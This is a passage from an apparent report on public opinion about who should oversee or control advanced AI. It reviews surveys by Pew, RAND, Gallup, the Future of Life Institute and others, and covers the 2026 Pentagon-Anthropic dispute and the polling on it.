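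*Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), describes an online survey of adults living in Singapore, which Pew's AI survey didn't cover. Respondents trusted Singapore's government, universities and military to oversee AI, but had low confidence in the United States, China and international organizations. A small, well-governed state may be able to regulate how its people use AI but have no control over who builds the most powerful systems.

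### Americans and the AI race

Americans' low trust in China matters more because many of them think China is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36% of American adults thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and 12% thought the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Another 18% thought the two were about equally advanced, and 33% weren't sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States was ahead, but even among Republicans, 30% named China and 17% the United States.

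In the same survey, 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it was not too important or not important at all. Among Republicans, 54% thought it was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. These shares are close to the 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats who trusted the United States to regulate AI in March 2025. Support for the administration may explain both results, although different people answered each time.

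Among Americans aged 65 or older, 56% said leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the 2025 survey, younger Americans trusted China on AI somewhat more than older ones did, although trust in China was low in every age group.

Americans who want their country to lead in AI may still expect other countries to lose out. In a Pew survey, 51% of adults thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% thought AI would narrow it. Pew didn't ask whether a wide American lead would make the gap worse, or whether people would accept a wider gap if it did.

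### Chinese opinion and the most powerful systems

Neither survey measured how much people in China trust the United States to regulate AI. Pew didn't survey China, and Gillespie and colleagues surveyed China but didn't ask about foreign governments. The reaction of more than a billion people in China would matter a great deal if an American company or the U.S. government became the single leader in AI.

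Pew also asked only about regulating the use of AI. Someone might trust the United States to make sensible rules for hiring software and still object to it being the only country with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. A French respondent could have been judging either how well Washington restrains American companies or how well it would protect people in France.

The same limit applies to the EU's strong result. People may trust the EU partly because it is better known for regulating AI than for building it, which may also be why AI researchers rated it highly in 2019. If the EU owned the most powerful systems and decided who could use them and for what, people in other countries might judge it more as they judge the United States.

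## One government or an international partnership: surveys that make people choose

Pew's respondents could say they trusted the European Union, the United States and China all at once, or none of them. A question that makes people choose one option comes closer to a situation in which a single actor leads. In several American polls that did this, more people chose an international arrangement than the United States acting alone. Support for the international arrangement falls when respondents are told that the United States would have to give up some control.

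### Who Americans would trust to run increasingly capable AI

In March and April 2025, Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's American Life Panel, asking whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. This question is more directly about advanced AI than most. Each person picked one of seven answers, shown in random order: the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

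"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues describe support for private firms and the U.S. government as moderate.

The paper's text gives the order of the answers but not their exact shares. The order implies that at least about one American in five chose "none" of the arrangements. Each of the two partnerships drew fewer people than "none" did, yet together they drew more than half of the people who chose an arrangement. If *n* is the share who chose "none", the partnerships' combined share was less than 2*n* and more than about (1 − *n*)/2, which is possible only if *n* was above roughly 20%.

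The result also doesn't mean that most Americans want a partnership to run these systems. If 30% chose "none", for example, "more than half" of the other 70% could be as few as 36% of all adults.

The partnership labels are ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken "a multinational partnership" to mean an alliance of large companies, and Sargent and colleagues shorten it to "multinationals" in one passage. "No oversight necessary" also doesn't fit a question about who should operate the systems, because someone has to operate them. Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as evidence about oversight, reasoning that people find it easier to think about who runs AI than about how to govern it. But respondents who wanted American companies to run the systems and an international body to inspect them could not say so.

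Respondents had already answered questions about rivalry with China, which might have pushed them towards the U.S. government. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a companion report on the same survey, 37% rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 10 out of 10, and 72% rated it at 6 or higher. Asked how concerned they would be if China led, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. The partnerships still did well, which makes the result more convincing.

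### How views on monitoring and China relate to the choice

Sargent and colleagues used multinomial logistic regression to see what kinds of people chose each arrangement. The method estimates how a person's odds of choosing each answer over a baseline, here "none of the above", vary with one trait when the others stay the same. The traits were sex, generation, household income and three ratings from 0 to 10: how important it is to monitor the most capable AI systems, how important U.S. leadership is, and how concerning Chinese leadership would be.

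The coefficient for the monitoring rating and the multinational partnership is 0.208 on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point of importance multiplies the odds of choosing the partnership over "none" by about 1.23 (*e*^0.208). For example, if 20 people who rate monitoring at 5 choose the partnership for every 40 who choose "none", then about 25 otherwise similar people who rate it at 6 would choose the partnership for every 40 who choose "none". The multiplier applies again with each further point, so at a rating of 10, about 57 would choose the partnership for every 40 who choose "none".

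The table converts the coefficients for all three ratings in the same way. A figure above 1 means that people who gave a higher rating were more likely to choose that answer over "none". "Unclear" marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Answer chosen instead of "none" | Per point of importance given to monitoring | Per point of importance given to U.S. leadership | Per point of concern about Chinese leadership |
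|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | Unclear |
| Public-private partnership | Unclear | 1.28 | Unclear |
| U.S. government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | Unclear |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | Unclear |

Nearly half of respondents (48%) rated the importance of monitoring at 10, and 78% rated it at 6 or higher. The people who cared most about it leaned towards the multinational partnership and, less strongly, the U.S. government, and away from private firms.

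People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the U.S. government or private firms. Someone with a concern level of 10 had nearly four times the odds of choosing the U.S. government over "none" as an otherwise similar person at 0. Sargent and colleagues suggest that tension with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States. The results partly support this. Concern about China had no clear effect on the choice between a multinational partnership and "none", but each extra point of concern lowered the odds of choosing the partnership over the U.S. government by about 17%.

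Concern about Chinese leadership in AI probably reflects general rivalry more than views on AI. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications considered U.S. leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership.

People in households earning $50,000 or more also had between 2.2 and 2.9 times the odds of choosing a public-private or multinational partnership over "none", compared with those in households earning less than $25,000. Men had about 2.6 times women's odds of choosing a public-private partnership or private firms over "none", but only 1.4 times women's odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

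These are all associations within a single survey, so they don't show that persuading people to care more about monitoring would lead them to favor an international body.

### Undecided or distrustful?

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to give one. These respondents may instead have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The difference matters for any future single leader, because undecided people might come to accept almost any arrangement, while people who distrust every option might resist whichever one they got.

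Some evidence supports the paper's interpretation. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without an opinion had few options besides "none". People who rated U.S. leadership as more important were also more likely to choose every one of the other answers over "none", including a foreign government. This is more likely because people who hadn't thought much about AI gave middling ratings and then chose "none" than because wanting America to lead made people trust foreign governments.

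The published coefficients show how large this effect is. For a woman born between 1965 and 1979 whose household earns between $50,000 and $100,000, the chance of choosing "none" would be roughly 40% if she gave a 5 on all three ratings and roughly 12% if she gave a 10 on all three. With 10s, her most likely choice would be a multinational partnership, at nearly 40%, compared with a little over 20% for the U.S. government, even though she would care as much as possible about beating China.

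Other evidence points to distrust. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose "none" over private firms, as one would expect if some of them had considered and rejected the firms. In Pew's February 2026 survey, at least a quarter of American adults had little or no confidence in either the government or companies on AI.

In a poll that asked about distrust directly, one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 people for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, which fits the idea that people unfamiliar with AI opt out of the question. But it was also 26% among those who did best on a quiz about what AI can already do and 30% among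 those who were very concerned about its long-term impact, and people in these two groups probably did have an opinion.

The "none" group in RAND's survey was therefore probably a mixture, and the size of each part can't be determined from the data. A future survey could separate the parts by offering both "not sure" and "I wouldn't trust any of these".

When pollsters give people no such way to avoid choosing, answers are divided among the options. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025, who should regulate AI. The technology industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. Those shares add up to nearly 100%, so few if any respondents could have chosen an international body or said they trusted none of the options.

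### Who should decide whether anyone builds it

The Future of Life Institute's poll also covered the fourth power over AI, deciding whether anyone should build it. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of system and chose who should determine "whether and how" to develop each. Expert-level AI, which is close to advanced AI, would perform as well as skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

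For both kinds of AI, the most popular choices were "international scientific organizations" and "national government regulatory agencies". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the national agencies "a very close second". Independent scientific organizations came third and technology companies fourth. The two kinds of scientific organization together had the support of about half of adults.

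The margin of error is 2.2 points, so a very close lead could be chance. The order also differed with respondents' quiz scores. The 61% with middling scores put international scientific organizations first for expert-level AI but national regulators first for superhuman AI. High scorers put international scientific organizations first for both, and low scorers put technology companies first for both. The strongest finding is that Americans split their support between scientists and regulators, and only a minority wanted the companies to decide.

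People may have chosen the decision-maker they expected to reach the decision they wanted. Those who wanted developers to proceed as normal or as fast as possible favored technology companies. A larger group wanted nobody to build the AI, or nobody to build it until it was proven safe (56% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI). If many of these people chose international scientists because they expected them to be cautious, they might stop supporting the scientists after a decision to go ahead.

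The institute campaigns on the risks of AI, so its wording deserves scrutiny. The descriptions presented both benefits and risks, but just before answering, respondents also read the alarming claim that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. In RAND's survey, the people who cared most about monitoring were the most drawn to a multinational partnership, so a description that worries people might raise support for international bodies.

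Although the institute's poll and RAND's differ in wording, sample and sponsor, both found an international option at or near the top of the list. Neither poll tested how people would react if an international body overruled their own government.

### Cooperation with allies and the price of sharing control

Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). The survey included a question about how the United States should develop its AI. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 42% favored working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% independently. The remaining quarter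 chose none of the three.

Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to favor the broad coalition (58% compared with 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work independently. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which suggests that many Americans want to lead in AI while working with other countries.

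The phrase "allies and friendly countries" in Gallup's question leaves out China, so the question doesn't measure support for an international body open to everyone. AP-NORC's *February 2026 W2 Topline* (2026) shows that 70% of Americans thought NATO membership was good for the United States, up from 57% in March 2025. A coalition of NATO members running the most powerful AI might be popular in the United States, but people in China would probably see it as no different from control by a single leader.

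Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults in a June 2026 follow-up. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers trust, use and training but not cooperation with allies, so the figures above describe opinion in spring 2025.

#### What happens when the question mentions the cost

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on how to govern AI, used either/or questions to find out what people would give up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that the firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between January 29 and February 4, 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 49% chose international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the same as advanced AI), while 41% chose having the United States keep full control of its own AI. The margin of error on that eight-point lead is about four points, so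 it is unlikely to be chance. Republicans were the only group to prefer national control.

In another part of the survey, support for international cooperation was 47%, but fell to 34% when the question added that the United States would have to cede control. By contrast, 87% thought it important to hold companies accountable for harm even if that created liability risks for them, almost the same share as when the question didn't mention those risks. Americans seem more willing to impose costs on companies than to limit their own country's freedom of action.

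The 34% is probably the more useful figure for judging the legitimacy of a single leader, because an international partnership with the most powerful AI could hardly lead unless its members, including the United States, gave up some control.

The 34% could also understate support. A treaty that limited what the United States could do with advanced AI would presumably limit China as well, but the question stressed what America would lose. Someone who dislikes ceding control might accept it in return for inspections of Chinese laboratories. A fairer test would state both sides of the bargain, ideally to a random half of respondents, with the other half seeing the original wording.

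#### The same choice in seven countries

Americans are not typical. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposals whose features varied at random (a conjoint design), which makes it possible to estimate how much each feature affected their choices.

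Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

People preferred safety to innovation, government to firms, and international to national rules. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but chose international rules only about 3 points more often than national ones, or roughly 51% or 52% of the time. This preference is much weaker than the 76% support for international law in the 47-country survey might suggest, where respondents could agree with every option.

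Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share authority because their countries have more to lose, as with opinion on trade. If that is right, support for an international partnership is weakest in the countries whose consent it would need most.

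People leaned most towards international rules on warfare, which makes sense because other countries' weapons affect them directly. They may feel the same about AI that could outperform humans at nearly everything, but the experiment didn't cover such AI.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which required following an instruction hidden in a question about news sources. Leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers probably don't explain them. The questions covered only AI regulation, and people might answer differently about an international body that built or ran AI.

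### Scientists, the United Nations and the new UN bodies

None of these results measures trust in the United Nations. RAND, Gallup and Fathom didn't name it in their questions, and the option that did best in the Future of Life Institute's poll was "international scientific organizations". People may have chosen that option more because it involved scientists than because it was international.

Independent experts also do well when questions are limited to the US. In Gallup's 2025 survey, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. In Fathom's early 2026 survey, 71% trusted independent experts on AI governance, ahead of technology companies (61%), federal agencies (51%) and elected officials (37%).

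Fathom's ranking of institutions by trust is more believable than its percentages. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on a survey in August and September 2025, puts trust in independent experts at 56%, technology companies at 50% and the federal government at 35%. A rise of 11 to 16 points for every kind of institution within five months would be surprising, especially as Pew found that confidence in the government on AI fell between 2024 and early 2026. A change in the wording or answer options is a more likely explanation. The ranking also suits Fathom's position that third-party experts should have a formal role in oversight, but Gallup's similar result makes it easier to believe.

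In surveys that named the UN, people have usually trusted scientific bodies more. Both the American public in 2018 and AI researchers in 2019 trusted CERN-like organizations more than the UN. Those results are too old to describe opinion now, but they are a reason not to count support for "international scientists" as support for the UN. A current poll of the UN's general popularity would only partly show how much people trust it on AI, since in Pew's 2025 data people trusted the United States and China less on AI than they liked them overall.

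The distinction matters more now that the UN has both a scientific body and a political forum for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in New York on March 3, 2026. That July, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to Geneva for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

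The panel, which assesses evidence, published its first findings on July 1, days before the Dialogue opened, according to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The findings cover seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights, and give member states shared evidence for their own decisions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel also found that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is a problem for any body that works by gathering evidence.

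The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned at its opening that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it. New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation (2026) recommends in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that they use the panel's work to guide it.

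Neither body can license a developer, inspect a data center or stop a company from training a model. The UN currently has none of the four powers. It doesn't develop or manage the most powerful AI, can't impose binding rules on the companies that do, and has no say over whether anyone builds it. Respondents who chose a "multinational partnership" to manage and operate increasingly capable AI chose something that doesn't exist. To create it, governments would have to hand over powers they have so far kept, the step that lowered support in Fathom's survey.

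Of the two, the panel is more likely to benefit from the public's regard for scientists. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels must maintain a fragile balance to keep their authority. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

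Public trust could also be fragile, since people may rate scientific bodies highly partly because those bodies have had little power over AI. Pollsters could test how much the UN's name matters by asking a random half of respondents about "an international scientific organization" and the other half about "the United Nations' scientific panel on AI". They could then ask each half whether they would still trust the body if it had the power to halt the development of an AI system.

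## The military or the company: the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over who decides what the military may do with a company's AI system. The dispute was about managing AI, one of the four powers over it. While it was going on, pollsters asked Americans which side they took, so their answers concern a real conflict between two of the actors that earlier surveys asked people to rate.

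### What the Pentagon wanted and what Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

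That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording added to all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), but Claude was the only model available on its classified systems.

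On February 24, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

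### The penalty and the courts

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

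The courts have ruled in opposite ways. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the opinion, explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit read the other law, from 2018, as covering anyone who manipulates a product, even with good intentions. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon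 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

That second designation is still in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

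The government has not enforced the ban consistently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the Air Force told contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month, contractors learned they could disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency was still using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and its officials argued they needed it to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

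### Each side's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about accountability. Trump wrote that decisions on how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a senior Pentagon official argued that the military issues only lawful orders and that using Claude legally would be the military's responsibility, not Anthropic's.

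Pentagon officials also made the practical argument that the military can't negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could change or disable the model during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

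Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

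The two courts disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over the military's use of Claude. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or see the military's prompts. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Both points can be true, since Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a battle but could have made the next version less likely to do some kinds of military work.

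Neither side disputed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from someone else, but they disagreed about what else it may do to a company that refuses its terms.

### The poll of February 25

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned the survey and published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

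In the survey, 53% of respondents thought private AI companies "should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used", including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Another 29% thought companies should have to give the military "full access to ensure national security". Among Democrats, 58% supported allowing restrictions, compared with 43% of Republicans. On a broader question, 67% of respondents said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government wants to use them differently.

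Among those aware of the dispute, 50% called penalizing Anthropic "government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent", and 35% called it necessary for national security. In this group, 57% of Democrats called it overreach, while Republicans were split, with 39% calling it overreach and 44% calling it necessary. The penalties were still only a threat at that point, and Trump and Hegseth announced them two days later.

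In its press release, ITIF presented the 50% and 35% as the views of all Americans. The memo's summary gives 47% and 29%, which are probably the results for the whole sample. If so, people who had followed the dispute leaned towards Anthropic slightly less than others did. Of the respondents, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many were giving a first reaction to a pollster's short description.

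### Polls taken after the penalties

Three other pollsters asked similar questions between March 6 and 12. By then Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and the United States was at war with Iran.

| Poll (2026) | Choice offered | Company's side (%) | Military's side (%) | Republicans on company's side (%) | Democrats on company's side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, February 25 | Companies may restrict use, or must give the military full access | 53 | 29 | 43 | 58 |
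| YouGov for The Economist, March 6–9 | Companies may restrict the military's use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44 | 25 | 24 | 64 |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | Anthropic, or Hegseth and the Department of War | 47 | 31 | 14 | 78 |

More people sided with the company than with the military in all three polls, but the company had a majority only in the first. The gap between the political parties grew from 15 points in the first poll to 40 in the second and 64 in the third. The figures in the second row come from YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,563 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. Those in the third row come from Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), an online survey of 1,541 registered voters.

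Trump's attack on the company may have moved Republicans towards the Pentagon, but naming Hegseth in the question could have done the same, and the polls also differed in whom they sampled. One poll for each wording isn't enough to separate these causes. Change Research also asked the same voters a more general question that named neither Anthropic nor Hegseth. On that question, 42% said a company should decide how the military uses its technology, 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agrees, and 23% wanted the two to compromise.

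In a fourth poll, Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8 for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes government surveillance. According to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% thought the government should not be able to compel companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for military operations. 66% thought the same about access for analyzing Americans' personal data, including 52% of Republicans. The sponsor's position is a reason for caution about both percentages, but less so about the 13-point difference between them, since the same people answered both questions.

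An open-ended question produced warmer reactions to Anthropic. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon had blacklisted it, and that OpenAI had taken the contract instead. It then asked what they thought about AI in war. People in both parties praised the refusal. The question left out the Pentagon's case, which may be why Republicans reacted so differently from those in the Change Research poll, 62% of whom sided with Hegseth.

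### Trust in the military to use AI

Americans have often rated the military above technology companies on AI. In 2018 it ranked second to university researchers on developing AI, though AI researchers gave it very low scores a year later. Defense organizations also did well in the 17-country survey of 2022. In a February 2024 survey by Morning Consult and the Stevens Institute of Technology, described by Local News Matters, around 55% of American adults trusted the military with AI. About the same share trusted health care organizations, and 29% trusted social media companies.

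No American survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated that ranking. The closest is ITIF's poll, which included a question about whom people trusted most on decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, the military and AI companies tied at 14% each, and 25% of respondents weren't sure. The tie could mean that the military's advantage has shrunk since 2024, but it could also reflect the forced-choice format or the timing, since the survey was about a dispute between the military and an AI company. Low trust in AI companies and their leaders is better established, in Anthropic's own survey and in Quinnipiac's September poll.

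Recent surveys have more data on particular military uses of AI, and support for those uses is weak. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. They were evenly divided on the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes (45% in favor and 44% against). In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support was higher when the question supposed that another country was already working on such weapons.

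### Trusting the military and siding with the company

Someone can trust the military more than AI companies and still side with Anthropic. Similarly, a patient may trust her surgeon far more than the anesthetic's maker and still want the surgeon to heed the maker's warning about who shouldn't receive it.

The two limits were popular in their own right, so many people could agree with Anthropic without thinking well of it. In ITIF's poll, 79% of respondents, and 81% of Republicans, wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, in which 75% agreed that such decisions should involve meaningful human judgment. The Stevens survey showed a similar difference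 between trust in an institution and support for its use of AI. In 2024, over half of adults trusted the military with AI, but only about a third wanted it to expand its use of AI.

Refusing a customer is also a smaller power than making its decisions. Anthropic wasn't asking to choose targets or direct operations, although Hegseth argued that its terms amounted to a veto over them. A person who wouldn't trust any AI company to make broad decisions about AI might still want it to be able to turn down a customer. People who distrust both the government and companies, a sizable group in Pew's surveys, have another reason to support such refusals, because each side then limits the other.

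People asked whether they trust "the military" may think of soldiers, but Anthropic's dispute was with Hegseth and Trump. In the Change Research poll, 44% of voters from military families, who presumably think well of the armed forces, sided with Anthropic and 35% with Hegseth. Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one, so many people's answers probably depended on their opinion of the administration.

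### What a real conflict adds to the ratings

The polls on the Anthropic dispute come closer than rating questions to showing which of two actors people would back if the two disagreed. They also show how quickly a conflict can divide people along party lines. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the shares of Republicans and Democrats with little or no confidence in companies on AI differed by 12 points. Two weeks later, the shares siding with Anthropic against the Secretary of War differed by 64 points.

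Some people also acted on their opinions by downloading Claude, which passed ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* (2026). In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the D.C. Circuit cited Amodei telling employees that the public and the media saw them "as the heroes". But downloads are poor evidence of what most people thought, because downloading an app is free and a small share of Americans can push one up the rankings.

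Most of the polls also presented the dispute as one that either the company or the military had to win, but some people wanted neither to. Many of the voters who chose "something else" in the Change Research poll called for Congress to oversee the matter. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, similarly argued that Congress should settle these questions by law instead of leaving them to "ad hoc standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms". If the polls had offered Congress or an independent board as an option, both the company and the military might have received less support.

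The questions that offered a choice between company limits and full military access left out the outcome both sides accepted in principle, where the company keeps its limits and the military buys from a competitor. Some respondents who chose the company may have meant only that nobody should have to sell. If a single company led in advanced AI, there might be no competitor to buy from, and that company's refusal would decide what the military could do. A pollster could test whether this affects answers by telling a random half of respondents that other companies offer equally good systems, and the other half that no other company does.

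## How much the answers depend on the question

Party divisions over the Anthropic dispute looked much wider when the pollster named Hegseth. Wording can matter as much in surveys about institutions. For example, pollsters have published figures of 26%, 44% and 31% for Americans' trust in their own government on AI, and a figure of 67% for those with little or no confidence in it.

### Four figures for one government

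The 26% comes from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. The 44% comes from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) and dates from March 2025. Ipsos found the 31% that same spring, according to Stanford HAI. The 67%, from February 2026, comes from Gottfried and colleagues. The table sorts the answers to each question in the same way.

| Survey | Actor named | Task | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | No opinion (%) | Positive among those with an opinion (%) |
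|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | U.S. federal government | Manage the development and use of AI | 26 | about 60 | 13 | 30 |
| Pew, March 2025 | The United States | Regulate the use of AI effectively | 44 | 47 | 9 | 48 |
| Ipsos, March–April 2025 | The respondent's government | Regulate AI responsibly | 31 | 58 | 11 | 35 |
| Pew, February 2026 | The U.S. government | Regulate the use of AI effectively | 25 | 67 | 7 | 27 |

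The "don't know" options explain almost none of the differences. Leaving out people with no opinion raises each positive figure by two to four points and slightly widens the gap between the highest and lowest.

Most of the gap between Pew's two surveys probably comes from the difference between their questions. Both surveys drew on the same randomly recruited panel, so sampling can't explain the gap, and time probably explains only a little of it. When Pew first asked about "the U.S. government", in August 2024, 62% had little or no confidence. If that share rose steadily to 67% in February 2026, it would have been about 64% in March 2025, when only 47% distrusted "the United States". On that assumption, about 17 of the 20 points between 47% and 67% come from the question and three from time.

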